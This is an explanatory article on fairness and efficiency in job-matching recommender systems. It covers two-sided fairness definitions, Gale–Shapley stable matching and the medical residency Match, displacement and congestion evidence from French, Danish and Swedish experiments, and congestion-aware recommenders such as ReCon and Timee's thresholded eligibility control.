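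Most interviewees began their definitions of fairness with qualifications. Kaya and Bogers combined the answers into two definitions. The first is that all qualified candidates for a job should have the same chance of reaching recruiters, whatever their age, gender or other sensitive characteristics. The second is that companies with similar vacancies should have the same chance of getting qualified candidates, whatever their size or popularity. Most answers concerned candidates, and only one recruiter's definition covered both sides. Two sales managers brought up fairness to companies, and one of them suspected that recruiters work harder for a big brand than for a small firm that may not buy again.

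The candidate definition would share attention equally between Dora and Emil if the employer would pick Emil 98% of the time, but probably not if it would pick him 10% of the time. The definition therefore provides a cut-off, which the Nash rule lacks. Someone still has to decide who is qualified, and Kaya and Bogers warn that relying on qualifications can perpetuate past disadvantages.

Some answers had little to do with exposure. One recruiter said that "fairness is also not wasting candidates time" on jobs nobody would interview them for, and several job seekers wanted employers to explain rejections. When Kaya and Bogers asked people to judge a list of 20 candidates, the discussion moved towards fairness between demographic groups. The interviews are useful for learning what people care about, but not how many people agree. Seven of the nine job seekers were men, and most companies the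 agency approached declined to take part.

### A test on job data

*Joint Modeling of Candidate and Recruiter Preferences for Fair Two-Sided Job Matching* (Rus, Mansoury and colleagues, 2026) uses partly synthetic data from the German professional network Xing. In that data, companies with a premium subscription posted 13% of the vacancies but received 72% of candidates' interactions.

The researchers trained one model to predict candidates' interest in jobs and another to predict recruiters' interest in candidates, then combined them:

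score = w × candidate's interest + (1 − w) × recruiter's interest

For each candidate, the program tried every weight w from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and kept the one that produced the fairest list. One version was designed to show German and foreign vacancies in proportion to their supply, and another did the same for premium and ordinary vacancies. The table compares both versions with a standard recommender and with FA*IR, an existing method that covers fairness only to vacancies. For the first three measures, lower is better. The Gini index measures how far recommendations concentrate on a few vacancies. Accuracy measures how well the list predicts candidates' choices, and profile fit is the share of three attributes (industry, discipline and seniority) on which candidate and job match.

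| Method | German–foreign gap | Premium gap | Gini index | Accuracy | Profile fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.00 | 7.57 | 0.85 | 0.16 | 20% |
| FA*IR, by country | 0.34 | 7.51 | 0.85 | 0.16 | 20% |
| Two-sided, by country | 0.75 | 6.77 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 24% |
| Two-sided, by premium status | 1.07 | 6.37 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 25% |

The two-sided versions spread recommendations over more vacancies and improved the fit between profiles and jobs, but they predicted candidates' choices much less accurately. FA*IR narrowed the country gap further without that loss of accuracy, but its lists were much less similar to the mix of countries in which candidates had previously shown interest.

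The evidence about recruiters is limited. The data contained only about 2,500 recruiter interactions, too few to train a model, so Rus and colleagues treated a candidate's click on a vacancy as a sign that the recruiter would like the candidate. This substitute overlapped with the real recruiter data by 55%. The "recruiter's interest" in the formula therefore largely reflects candidates' interest, and the study can't establish that the method is fair to employers.

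### Can a company claim fairness?

A company with an unfilled job doesn't suffer the way a person without work does. Kaya and Bogers don't claim that unfairness harms companies and job seekers alike. A critic could accept the whole argument about Emil and still deny that it applies to employer Z.

In the six-party example, if the platform multiplies only the candidates' values, assignment 3 beats assignment 6 by 270 to 240, and Chloe goes back to Z. When the platform counts both sides, she gets her first choice partly because of an employer's claim.

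Z may be a small business, and neglected employers may stop posting vacancies. These are reasons to give Z's claim some weight, though less than Chloe's. The platform can do this by raising employers' values to the power of a quarter before multiplying, so that a proportional gain for an employer counts a quarter as much as the same gain for a candidate. Assignment 6 still wins, though only by about 840 to 832.

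A platform could also hold the two sides to different standards. *Fairness and Efficiency in Two-Sided Matching Markets* (2025) takes the assignment of teaching assistants to university courses as its model. It applies a welfare measure to one side and limits envy on the other. A job platform could limit envy among candidates and add up employers' gains.

### From equal exposure to good jobs

Exposure to a vacancy only gives a candidate the chance to compete for it. In *FEIR*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2023) imagine a platform that shows two candidates the same vacancy. Neither envies the other's list, but if their suitability scores are 0.4 and 0.8, the weaker candidate will probably apply without success. Li and colleagues call this inferiority and measure it by adding up how much more suitable the rival is for each vacancy that both candidates see.

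Li and colleagues' method adjusts an existing recommender's output to reduce envy and inferiority while keeping the lists attractive. On data from the job board CareerBuilder, with ten recommendations per person, it could cut inferiority by 92% while keeping at least 95% of the lists' original value to candidates. But a platform can easily keep weaker candidates from losing to stronger ones by not showing them the jobs that stronger candidates want. Li and colleagues acknowledge that reducing inferiority tends to make recommendations less attractive. The job data used a single score for how much people wanted a job and how well they suited it, so the test couldn't show what happens to people who want jobs slightly beyond their reach.

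A better reply is to share out the value of jobs instead of exposure or matches, for example by maximising the product of candidates' expected surpluses from the vacancies they see. The six-party example already multiplies values, which is why Chloe gets X rather than just a share of employers' attention. But X values her at only 3 and would much rather have Ana or Ben, who both prefer X to the jobs they get in assignment 6. The platform can't make X hire Chloe, even if it puts her at the top of X's list.

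## The case for stable matching

Assignment 6 probably wouldn't last, because Ana and X would rather be matched with each other and could undo it with one phone call. On the stability view, the platform should look for a stable matching, which no candidate and employer would both leave to pair with each other.

Stable matching is attractive because the platform doesn't have to weigh anyone's gains. Maximising total welfare requires a common scale, and maximising Nash welfare requires a zero point. Stability requires only each party's ranking, including which options they would refuse, so multiplying one party's values by ten makes no difference. Nobody has to accept a worse match for the good of the market either, because any partner they would prefer would rather keep what it already has.

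A stable matching also removes one kind of grievance. Ben may envy Ana for her job at X, but he can't complain that X turned him down for somebody it ranked below him.

### How deferred acceptance works

Gale and Shapley (2013), in *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage*, a paper first published in 1962, proved that a stable matching always exists in a market with two sides. Their proof is a procedure for finding one, now known as deferred acceptance:

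1. Every candidate applies to their first choice.
2. Each employer holds on to the applicant it likes best, without accepting them yet, and rejects the rest. An employer with several posts holds as many applicants as it has posts.
3. Each rejected candidate applies to their next choice.
4. Each employer compares the new applicants with those it is holding, keeps the best and rejects the rest.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until no rejected candidate has anywhere left to apply. Employers then hire the people they are holding.

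In the six-party example, Ana, Ben and Chloe all apply to X, which holds Ana. Ben and Chloe then apply to Y, which holds Ben. Chloe applies to Z, which has no other applicant, and the procedure ends with assignment 1.

The matching procedure always ends, because no candidate applies to the same employer twice. With n candidates and n employers, it takes at most n² − 2n + 2 rounds.

The result is stable because employers only replace a candidate with one they prefer. Suppose a candidate prefers another employer to the one they were matched with. They must have already applied there and lost to someone the employer liked better. The employer may have replaced that person since, but only with someone it liked even more, so it would not want to switch.

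### The side that proposes does best

Employers can also make the offers while candidates hold them. This version produces a stable matching too, but sometimes a different one. Suppose candidates P and Q and employers M and N have these preferences:

| | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate P | M | N |
| Candidate Q | N | M |
| Employer M | Q | P |
| Employer N | P | Q |

If candidates propose, P applies to M and Q applies to N. Each employer has only one applicant, so the procedure ends at once. Both candidates get their first choice and both employers get their second. If employers propose, M makes an offer to Q and N makes one to P. Both employers then get their first choice and both candidates get their second. Each matching is stable because everyone on one side has their first choice.

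Gale and Shapley used the same example, with colleges in place of employers. They favoured the applicants on the principle that "other things being equal, students should receive consideration over colleges", which they admitted was vague. Stability alone gives no reason to prefer either matching, so a platform that hoped to avoid taking sides would still have to choose between them, deliberately or at random.

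The same conflict exists in larger markets. As long as nobody is indifferent between two options, the candidate-proposing version gives every candidate the best job they could have in any stable matching. Gale and Shapley proved this by showing that no employer rejects a candidate it could have in a stable matching. Suppose employer E were the first to do so, by rejecting Fay in favour of Gus. The employers that have already rejected Gus are ones he could never have in a stable matching, so E is the best employer he could have in one. If a stable matching gave Fay the job at E, Gus would be worse off than at E, and he and E would both prefer each other, so the matching would not be stable after all.

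The economist Alvin Roth explains in *Deferred Acceptance Algorithms* (2007), a review of the theory, that the employers get their worst stable outcome. If an employer did even worse in another matching, the candidate it had lost would be worse off there too. The two would leave their partners for each other, so that matching would not be stable. Surprisingly, candidates all agree on which stable matching is best even though they compete for the same jobs, so the conflict over which is best is entirely between candidates and employers.

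Some markets have a stable matching that favours neither side. In another of Gale and Shapley's examples, with three people on each side, one stable matching gives everyone on one side their first choice and everyone on the other their last. A second does the reverse, and a third gives all six people their second choice. The market of P, Q, M and N has no such compromise.

The choice of side doesn't affect who goes without a job. In these simple markets, the same candidates are unmatched and the same posts are empty in every stable matching. Roth proved a stronger result that applies to rural hospitals, which often struggle to recruit doctors. A hospital with an empty post in one stable matching gets exactly the same staff in all of them, so no stable procedure can help it.

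The candidates' best stable matching can be worse for them than an unstable one. In one of Roth's examples, two candidates get their second choices and a third gets their last choice. The first two could swap jobs and both get their first choice without affecting the third. But the new matching would be unstable, because the third candidate and one of the employers would prefer each other to their assigned matches.

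### Who can safely be honest

Deferred acceptance uses the rankings people submit, and someone may gain by submitting a false one. Roth proved in *The Economics of Matching* (1982) that no procedure can always produce a stable matching and also make honest ranking the best strategy for everyone.

The market of P, Q, M and N proves it. Any stable procedure has to choose one of the two stable matchings. If it chooses the one that candidates prefer, M gets P. But if M falsely claims that it would never hire P, the only stable matching given that claim pairs M with Q and N with P, so M gets its first choice. If the procedure chooses the matching that employers prefer, P can gain in the same way by falsely claiming to be unwilling to work for N.

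A platform can still make honesty safe for one side. When candidates propose, no candidate can gain from a false ranking, and neither can an AI agent that submits one for them. *The College Admissions Problem Is Not Equivalent to the Marriage Problem* (Roth, 1985) shows that no stable procedure can guarantee the same for employers with several posts, even if they propose. This is a practical reason to let candidates propose wherever large employers recruit, since the platform can offer the guarantee only to candidates.

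### How American doctors get their first jobs

In the market for medical residencies, the first jobs American doctors take after their degree, an institution chose which side to favour. Hospitals used to compete for students by hiring them earlier and earlier. By 1945, according to Roth's review, they were hiring almost two years before graduation. Medical schools then agreed to withhold information about students until a fixed date, but hospitals began to demand immediate answers, before students could find out what other offers they might get.

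Medical associations replaced this scramble with a clearinghouse, now called the National Resident Matching Program and widely known as the Match. Students and hospitals submit ranked lists, and an algorithm uses them to assign students to hospitals. Roth later showed that the procedure the clearinghouse adopted in 1952 was equivalent to deferred acceptance with hospitals proposing. Gale and Shapley published their deferred acceptance algorithm ten years after the clearinghouse adopted its procedure.

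An exchange in a medical journal in 1995 started a bitter dispute about whether the Match favoured hospitals. Public Citizen's Health Research Group, the American Medical Student Association and the student section of the American Medical Association called for a new algorithm or more accurate advice to applicants. Some critics accused the organisers of bad faith. Defenders said the algorithm had grown out of the traditional practice of hospitals making offers. The Match commissioned Roth and Elliott Peranson, whose company ran matching services, to design an alternative, and in May 1997 its board voted to let applicants propose from 1998.

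In *The Effects of the Change in the NRMP Matching Algorithm*, Roth and Peranson (1997) compared the programme-proposing and applicant-proposing versions of the algorithm, using the preference lists submitted in 1987 and from 1993 to 1996. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 applicants, at most about two dozen people a year, would have received a different match, as would about 0.5% of residency programmes. Most of the affected applicants did better when applicants proposed, but a few did worse, which can't happen in a simple market.

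The exceptions arise because some jobs in the Match depend on others. For example, about 4% of applicants apply as couples who want to work near each other, and a market with couples may have no stable matching. Roth describes a case in which a couple will move only if they can work at hospitals 1 and 2. A single applicant would take either job but prefers hospital 1. Hospital 1 prefers its member of the couple to the single applicant, and hospital 2 prefers the single applicant. If the couple take the jobs, hospital 2 drops its member of the couple for the single applicant. The couple leave, the single applicant moves to hospital 1, and the job at hospital 2 is open again. The couple can then return, and the cycle repeats. In practice, the Match had found a stable matching every year since at least the mid-1970s.

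The decision about who proposes matters even though it affects few people. A different match can send an applicant to a different city, whereas most of the affected programmes would have had only one different resident. Since the total number of jobs filled hardly changed, the fact that applicants have more to lose was a good reason to let them propose.

The Match also faced a lawsuit in 2002, when three former residents alleged that it was a conspiracy to hold down wages. Roth, who had helped design the system, reports that he and Muriel Niederle found no difference in pay between specialties with and without centralised matching. Congress passed a law in 2004 that described the Match as pro-competitive and confirmed that antitrust law doesn't forbid it.

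### Why the choice of side often matters little

The lists that Roth and Peranson used might have hidden a larger effect, because applicants could already have been ranking programmes strategically. To test this, Roth and Peranson simulated markets in which they knew everyone's true preferences, and the differences were similarly small.

People on the same side of the market often have similar preferences. If all candidates rank employers in the same order and all employers rank candidates in the same order, the only stable matching pairs the top candidate with the top employer, the second with the second, and so on. This happens in the six-party example, where assignment 1 results whichever side proposes.

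The other reason that few applicants are affected by which side the system favours is that nobody can interview everywhere, so applicants rank only some programmes. When people's preferences are unrelated and everyone ranks everyone on the other side, the share of applicants affected grows with the market. But the share was below 0.1% with more than 10,000 applicants and 15 programmes on each list, and about 2% in a market with about 100 posts and at most ten programmes on each list.

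Unequal numbers can also determine which side gets the better matches. Ashlagi, Kanoria and Leshno (2017), in *Unbalanced Random Matching Markets*, studied markets in which everyone ranks everyone on the other side at random. With 1,000 people on each side, the side that proposes gets about its 7th choice on average, and the other side gets about its 145th. If one side has 1,001 people instead, almost everyone has the same partner in every stable matching. The smaller side gets about its 7th choice and the larger side about its 145th, whichever side proposes.

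One extra person can have a large effect on a matching market. Suppose 1,001 candidates compete for 1,000 jobs. The candidate left over would accept any employer, so the few employers that rank this person highly have a useful alternative. Those employers do better, and the people they hire do worse. Other employers that like those people then do better too, and the effect spreads through the market.

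So in this model, scarcity determines which side does well, not the designer. But the model assumes very long lists. Kanoria, Min and Qian (2020), in *Which Random Matching Markets Exhibit a Stark Effect of Competition?*, found that the scarcer side's advantage largely disappears when lists are shorter than about (ln n)² entries in a market of n people, which is 48 entries for 1,000 people and 117 for 50,000. With shorter lists, the average rank of the match people get, on either side, is roughly the square root of the list's length, so people who rank 25 options get about their fifth choice.

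Kanoria and colleagues also used real preference lists from nearly 75,000 applicants for 73,000 high school places in an American city. The results changed only gradually as they removed or duplicated up to 20,000 applicants at random. A few extra job seekers are therefore unlikely to change a real job market much, though a large surplus still matters.

The choice of side can matter. *A Direct Proof of the Short-Side Advantage in Random Matching Markets* (2025) notes that the tendency towards few stable matchings is weaker in markets with local structure, and many people look for work only near home. A platform that has rankings can check whether the choice matters by running the procedure both ways and counting how many matches change.

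### Why Ana and X leave

The table lists the pairs in the six-party example who would both prefer each other to what they got. Economists call them blocking pairs.

| Assignment | Total | Blocking pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ana–X, Ben–Y, Chloe–Z | 35 | None |
| 2. Ana–X, Ben–Z, Chloe–Y | 31 | Ben–Y |
| 3. Ana–Y, Ben–X, Chloe–Z | 42 | Ana–X |
| 4. Ana–Y, Ben–Z, Chloe–X | 37 | Ana–X, Ben–X |
| 5. Ana–Z, Ben–X, Chloe–Y | 39 | Ana–X, Ana–Y |
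| 6. Ana–Z, Ben–Y, Chloe–X | 38 | Ana–X, Ana–Y, Ben–X |

Only assignment 1 is stable. Ana and X would undo assignment 3 (the highest total), assignment 5 (the best for employers) and assignment 6 (the highest Nash welfare).

Stability can lower the total. When Ana and X leave assignment 3, Ben and Y have to settle for each other, and the total falls from 42 to 35.

The definition of stability also ignores how much a pair would gain by leaving. In assignment 6, Ana would gain 6 and X would gain 7, so they have a strong reason to leave. In assignment 3, the pair would gain only 1 each, which might not be worth another round of interviews. If either of them decided it wasn't, assignment 3 would hold. If pay were flexible, Y could also keep Ana by raising her salary enough. A platform might therefore look for a high total among matchings that nobody has much reason to leave, but it would need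 to know how strongly people feel about their options as well as how they rank them.

Another limitation is that stability takes every ranking as given. If X preferred Ana to Ben only because of prejudice, deferred acceptance would still send Ben to Y.

### Markets without lists or binding results

The main practical objection is that a job platform, unlike a clearinghouse, has no complete rankings from either side and can't make anyone accept the result. Most candidates have never heard of most vacancies. Roth and Peranson's *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians* describes how, even in the Match, applicants and programmes rank each other only after interviews. A job platform does most of its work before that stage, when it helps people decide whom to approach. A platform could predict the missing rankings, but a matching based on wrong predictions may not be stable.

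Asking people to carry out the procedure themselves can also go wrong. Roth describes how employers of clinical psychologists once filled posts by telephone under rules much like deferred acceptance. They began making offers at 9 a.m. on selection day, and candidates could hold only one at a time. But offers expired at 4 p.m., before the process could finish. Employers therefore asked candidates to promise in advance to accept immediately, and often made offers to those who promised. The market moved to a centralised clearinghouse in 1999.

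Supporters of stability can reply that people will bypass recommendations that ignore stability. The best evidence comes from Britain's National Health Service. In the 1960s, hiring dates for new doctors there crept earlier, and the regions then set up their own clearinghouses. According to Roth, regions mostly abandoned the unstable procedures and kept the stable ones. The regions differed in other ways too, but laboratory experiments have also compared the two kinds of clearinghouse.

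The American Match had a similar problem with couples. In the early 1970s it tried to place both partners in the same area, but it didn't ask them which pairs of jobs they wanted. Couples often turned down the jobs it gave them and arranged better ones themselves.

Reformers proposed an early round of acceptances for posts in obstetrics and gynaecology. *Early vs Single Match in the Transition to Residency* (2023) simulated this plan using applicants' and programmes' rank lists from 2014 to 2021, and found that it would leave many applicants and programmes preferring each other to their matches. The simulation can't show how many of them would act on that preference.

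In all these cases, people had a good idea of their alternatives. Ana and X can undo assignment 3 only if they find each other. If the platform never shows Ana the vacancy, they might not, at least until she looks elsewhere. The reply is therefore strongest when candidates search widely or the employer is well known.

Some markets seem to come close to stability without a clearinghouse. Ashlagi and colleagues cite research in which stable matchings predicted who paired up in online dating and in the Indian marriage market. If job markets work similarly, a platform that aims for assignment 3 may end up near assignment 1 anyway, after some broken agreements. Stability may then be more useful for predicting which plans will fail than as a goal.

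Stable matching also doesn't prevent congestion at the application stage. In *Congestion (and lawsuits) in applications for medical residency*, Roth (2026) says that the Match still handles offers well, but that electronic applications have caused congestion before it begins. Applicants often apply to dozens of programmes, and a doctor who is suing over the application fees sent 81 applications.

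## Congestion and displacement among applicants

A doctor who sends 81 applications leaves programmes with less time to read everyone else's, and recommendations can cause the same problem on a larger scale. A list of recommended jobs that would suit a candidate if nobody else changed their behaviour may no longer suit them once thousands of people follow similar lists. If advice helps one candidate only by taking a job from another, a platform that serves each candidate separately does nothing for candidates as a group.

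### Losing to a crowd and losing to one person

Congestion and displacement often occur together, but either can happen alone. Suppose a bakery has one vacancy, which Ivo has found by himself and would get. The platform recommends it to Hana, who applies and gets the job instead. Hana has displaced Ivo, but there is no congestion because only two people applied. Now suppose a warehouse has a vacancy that nobody has noticed, and the platform recommends it to 50 people, who all apply. One of them gets a job that would otherwise have stayed empty, so the hire displaces nobody. But because of congestion, the other 49 have each wasted an application that might have filled a post elsewhere.

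A platform can relieve congestion by showing different vacancies to different people. That won't help Ivo if the bakery is the only employer in town, because the platform can then only influence whether he or the other applicant gets the job. Displacement does less harm if the displaced applicant soon finds another job that would otherwise have stayed empty.

Some displacement may be desirable. If Hana has been out of work for two years and Ivo has another offer, a public employment service might be glad that she got the job. The service should then defend the recommender as a way of distributing jobs, since the recommender hasn't created any.

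Employers also respond to extra applicants. In a model by Bagga and Mann (2026), technology that makes contact easier leads firms to be more selective and keep vacancies open longer. A recommender that generates more applications therefore won't necessarily produce more hires.

### Why an ordinary trial misses both

An ordinary trial gives recommendations to a random half of job seekers and compares how many people in each half find work. This works if the other half do as well as they would have without the recommender, but they may do worse if the two halves compete for the same jobs.

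The table shows what a researcher might find in several hypothetical towns as the share of job seekers with advice rises. Each town has 1,000 job seekers and 500 jobs that employers will fill whatever happens. Advice gives people an advantage over those without it but creates no jobs.

| Share with advice | Find work, with advice | Find work, without advice | Find work, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
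| 0% | – | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 57.5% | 47.5% | 50% |
| 50% | 55% | 45% | 50% |
| 75% | 52.5% | 42.5% | 50% |
| 100% | 50% | – | 50% |

In a trial in any of the middle three towns, applicants given advice would be ten percentage points more likely to find work than those not given it, but giving everyone the advice would not raise the chance of work at all.

Trials miss congestion partly because they are small. If a platform advises one job seeker in a hundred, the people it advises rarely compete with each other. The trial can measure their gain accurately and still be a poor guide to what would happen if everybody got the same advice.

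Researchers can detect both congestion and displacement by randomising twice. They first randomly assign each area a share of job seekers to advise, then randomly choose which job seekers in the area get the advice. If people without advice do worse where many others have it than where nobody does, the advice is displacing them. If people with advice gain less as the share rises, they are probably competing for the same jobs. The areas must be separate labour markets, because people who commute between areas spread the effects. The method also needs many areas, since even a town with 1,000 job seekers provides only one observation of the effect of a given share.

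### What happened as more people got help

In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2013), Crépon, Duflo and colleagues studied job-placement help for young, educated job seekers in France. The share offered help varied by area, from nobody to everybody. Those offered help were more likely to find a stable job, but partly at the expense of similar job seekers who weren't, especially where the labour market was weak. The programme seems to have had very little net benefit. Because the programme relied on placement services rather than an algorithm, the study is better evidence about competition between job seekers than about recommender systems.

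*The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* (Altmann, Glenny and colleagues, 2023) reports a Danish experiment that gave unemployed people automated advice through an online dashboard, which showed information about vacancies and suggested occupations to consider. The experiment varied the share of job seekers with access by region. Where fewer than half had access, the dashboard raised users' working hours and earnings by 8.5–9.5%.

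Altmann and colleagues found that when a higher share of job seekers had the dashboard, its users substantially harmed one another by applying for similar vacancies. According to Chiang and colleagues, a 2026 version of the study also finds that gains in employment and earnings shrink as more people receive the advice.

The two studies differ in who was harmed. In France, the programme mainly harmed people who didn't receive help, so an ordinary trial would have overstated the benefit by comparing participants with them. In Denmark, people who received the advice harmed each other. A small pilot there would have correctly found that the dashboard helped its users, but could have misled the government into expecting the same gain for everyone.

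Advice helped a good deal while few people had it, so the Danish result is still no reason to withhold it. But a suggestion such as "consider warehouse work" can send many people to the same employers, whereas lists of individual vacancies can at least differ from person to person.

### 59 million recommendations in Sweden

The largest test of such lists took place on Platsbanken, the Swedish public employment service's job board, which carries almost all the country's vacancies. Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot (2023), in *How can AI improve search and matching?*, built a recommender that suggests vacancies clicked on by people with similar click histories. The test ran from April 2021 to March 2022 and covered 1.9 million users and 605,000 vacancies. To limit crowding, the researchers excluded any vacancy with more than 200 clicks in the previous 30 days, roughly the most popular 15%.

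The experiment randomised both job seekers and vacancies. The system made a list of recommended vacancies for every user but showed only half of the users their lists. The site also never displayed a randomly chosen half of the vacancies as recommendations, even when they were on a user's list. The 59 million recommendations are pairs of a registered job seeker and a vacancy on that person's list, including those the site did not display.

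Users who saw their lists clicked on the recommended vacancies 44% more often. Their total clicks rose by only 0.4%, so they mostly switched from one vacancy to another. In the March 2023 draft, recommendations raised the share of people who found any work by about 0.4 percentage points from 60.5%, an increase of 0.7%. *Direct Empirical Evidence on Labor Market Search Theories*, a later report on CORDIS, the European Union's research portal, puts the increase at 0.6% and the total at around 500 extra matches in a year.

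The researchers looked for congestion by studying users who never saw their lists of recommendations. These users applied equally often to vacancies the site was recommending to others and to vacancies it was withholding, so any difference in how often they got the jobs should reflect competition from people who saw recommendations. They were 1.5% less likely to get a job at the recommended vacancies than at the withheld ones.

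Le Barbanchon and colleagues broke down the roughly 2% increase in hires at listed vacancies. Extra applications would have raised hires by 3.1% if they had succeeded at a uniform rate. They succeeded less often than the applications they replaced, which reduced the increase by about one percentage point. Congestion reduced it by less than 0.1 points, which the researchers call negligible.

That figure covers only the success that the extra applications lost to crowding. The recommended vacancies also became harder to get for people in both groups who would have applied anyway, and comparing the groups cancels out this loss. A 1.5% disadvantage at half of the listed vacancies averages out at 0.75%, more than a third of the 2% gain. The actual loss is probably smaller, because people who followed the recommendations left the other vacancies easier to get. But the breakdown doesn't show that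 displacement was negligible.

As a second check, the researchers compared whole markets. For the last five months, they divided each region outside Stockholm into a high-skill and a low-skill market, paired similar markets and withheld recommendations from one market in each pair. Vacancies that the site never recommended received slightly fewer clicks and applications in markets with recommendations than in those without, but the difference could be due to chance. This comparison is reassuring for employers whose vacancies aren't recommended, but it doesn't directly test whether job seekers without recommendations lost jobs.

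Employers' records show that firms with more recommended vacancies did not hire significantly more people. This is what one would expect if the recommender only changed who got the jobs. However, a recommended vacancy received only about 2% more applications, and the researchers say the test may have been too weak to detect extra hires.

Le Barbanchon and colleagues think they found less crowding than the Danish researchers because the Swedish recommendations were personalised. Leaving out popular vacancies probably helped too. The effect on hires was concentrated among the least popular vacancies, where an extra applicant has a better chance. So the experiment suggests that a recommender can avoid most congestion if its designers take precautions, but it can't show that a recommender without those precautions would be harmless.

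The size of the benefit is also uncertain. The March 2023 draft by Le Barbanchon and colleagues reports that showing someone a vacancy made them about 10% more likely to work for that employer. Another version of the abstract puts the increase at 5% and again describes congestion as limited.

### Moving applicants to less crowded markets

To reduce congestion, the French experiment by Behaghel and colleagues, which raised women's job-finding rate by 2%, used recommendations to redirect some job seekers from markets with too many applicants to markets with too few. The researchers estimate that this eased competition in the crowded markets more than it increased competition elsewhere, so total employment rose. The estimate depends on assumptions about how effects spread between markets.

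However, people can't move freely between markets. Job seekers followed specific recommendations, but their chances of being hired after applying varied greatly, probably because changing occupation is hard. Recommending vacancies with no other applicants does little to help people who can't do those jobs.

### Spreading candidates with optimal transport

A platform that wants to spread applicants out needs a rule for deciding whom to steer away from a popular vacancy. The simplest rules adjust the vacancies' scores. *ReCon* (Mashayekhi, Lijffijt and colleagues, 2023) describes a method proposed for LinkedIn that forecasts how many applications each vacancy will receive, then lowers the scores of vacancies likely to get too many and raises the scores of those likely to get too few.

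Their own method, ReCon, uses optimal transport. It treats each candidate as having an equal amount of attention to give, and each vacancy as having room for an equal amount. The program fills in a table with a row for every candidate and a column for every vacancy, where each entry is the attention that a candidate gives a vacancy. Each row must use up that candidate's attention, and each column must use up that vacancy's room. Among all such tables, the program looks for the one with the lowest total cost, where the cost of a pair is

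d = log((1 − p)/p)

Here p is the recommender's score for the pair, between 0 and 1, so a better match has a lower cost. Suppose two candidates, Jin and Lea, have these scores for two vacancies:

| | Vacancy A | Vacancy B |
|---|---|---|
| Jin | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Lea | 0.8 | 0.3 |

An ordinary recommender ranks A first for both Jin and Lea. Optimal transport compares the total cost of each possible assignment. Giving A to Jin and B to Lea has a cost of −2.2 + 0.8, or about −1.4, while giving B to Jin and A to Lea has a cost of −1.4 − 1.4, or −2.8. It chooses the second assignment because the total is lower. Jin gets a slightly worse fit than he would with A, but Lea avoids a much worse one.

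ReCon applies this idea while training the recommender:

1. The recommender scores every pair of candidate and vacancy.
2. The program finds the cheapest plan for those scores, using the Sinkhorn shortcut that Tomita and Yokoyama also used.
3. It adjusts the recommender to predict applications better and also to reduce the cost of the plan. This raises scores for pairs in the plan and lowers them for other pairs.
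4. It repeats the process, then sorts each candidate's list by the final scores.

The weight λ (lambda) sets how much the transport cost counts compared with predicting applications. If λ is zero, the system is an ordinary recommender.

Mashayekhi and colleagues tested ReCon on ten days of applications from the Flemish public employment service and ten days from CareerBuilder. They trained it on the first six days, used the seventh to choose settings, and checked whether its lists contained the vacancies that people applied to in the last three. With some weights, it spread vacancies more evenly and predicted applications about as well as the original recommender, or slightly better. Other weights gave a worse trade-off, so a platform would have to choose the weight carefully.

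The test may exaggerate how much spreading applicants across vacancies worsens recommendations. It scores a system on how well it predicts where people applied, and many of them probably applied to crowded vacancies. If ReCon recommends a less crowded vacancy that someone didn't apply to, the test counts this as a mistake, even if they would have been hired. Only a trial that recorded hires could show whether candidates were better off.

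ReCon also gives every vacancy the same exposure, a choice Mashayekhi and colleagues made for simplicity. A warehouse that needs 40 people therefore gets no more exposure than a café that needs one, which can leave the warehouse short of staff while too many people apply to the café.

### Exposure in proportion to unfilled places

Timee, Japan's largest platform for spot work, has this problem every day. Spot work means single shifts, lasting from an hour to a full day, in places such as restaurants, shops and warehouses. Employers describe a job in a template and use it to post shifts whenever they need people. Workers save templates as favourites and get a notification when a new shift appears. The first worker to apply gets the shift, and the employer doesn't choose between applicants.

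Timee's existing recommender shows each worker the 16 templates they are most likely to save. In *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists*, Sekiya, Otani and colleagues (2026) point out that a popular template may rarely have a shift available. They compare this to an online shop promoting attractive items that are often out of stock.

Their alternative, thresholded eligibility control, restricts how many workers can see each template. It works in rounds:

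1. Each template has a score. After every round, the program adds 50 points for each place the employer posted and another 125 for each place that stayed empty.
2. It then subtracts points according to how often it recommended the template, so that the total across all templates stays the same. A template with empty places and little exposure therefore rises.
3. It ranks the templates by score and gives each a threshold, which is the share of all points held by that template and those below it. The highest-ranked template has a threshold of 1.
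4. It puts workers in random order and gives each position on each worker's list a time between 0 and 1. Positions further down the list have later times, as do workers further back in the order.
5. At each position, a template is eligible if its threshold is at least as high as the time. The program picks the eligible template that the worker is most likely to save. If none is eligible, it ignores the thresholds.

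Suppose four templates, A to D, have 40, 30, 20 and 10 points, and each list has two positions. The templates' thresholds are 1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A worker in the middle of the order has a time of 0.25 for the first position and 0.75 for the second. A, B and C have thresholds above 0.25, so they are eligible for the first position, but only A has a threshold above 0.75 and is eligible for the second. If this worker likes D best and C next, the list will be C, then A. Only workers in the first fifth of the order can see D. The program limits very high scores so that no template dominates the lists.

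Once the program has set the thresholds, it can make every worker's list at the same time, which matters on a platform with more than a million active users a month. A related method with explicit quotas has to make its choices one after another, because each choice uses up part of a quota.

Sekiya and colleagues simulated a market with 1,000 workers and 838 templates, based on Timee's data from Hokkaido in 2024. The job-finding rate is the share of workers looking for a shift in a round who got one, and the fill rate is the share of places that employers filled.

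| Method | Job-finding rate | Fill rate |
|---|---|---|
| Existing recommender | 57.6% | 67.4% |
| Same limit for every template | 64.2% | 75.3% |
| Quotas based on posted and unfilled places | 69.5% | 81.4% |
| Thresholded eligibility control | 70.0% | 82.2% |

The two best methods concentrated recommendations on fewer templates than the existing recommender did, but they chose templates with work to offer. Under thresholded eligibility control, templates that regularly posted shifts appeared on about 36 lists per round and the rest on about three, whereas under the existing recommender both kinds appeared on about 19. A platform that wants to reduce congestion should therefore compare exposure with the number of available places, which measures of equality such as the Gini index don't take into account.

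### A month in Aomori

Timee field-tested the new method from 12 January to 11 February 2026. Sekiya and colleagues randomly assigned the new method to Aomori and the old one to the neighbouring prefecture of Iwate. They assigned prefectures instead of individual workers because workers in the same area compete for the same shifts.

The researchers compared how the two prefectures changed from the ten days before the launch. Aomori gained about nine matches a day relative to Iwate, with a standard error of 4.4. The number of templates workers saved each day barely changed, with an estimated fall of 40 and a standard error of 52. This is consistent with the method's aim of sacrificing some popularity to direct people to available shifts.

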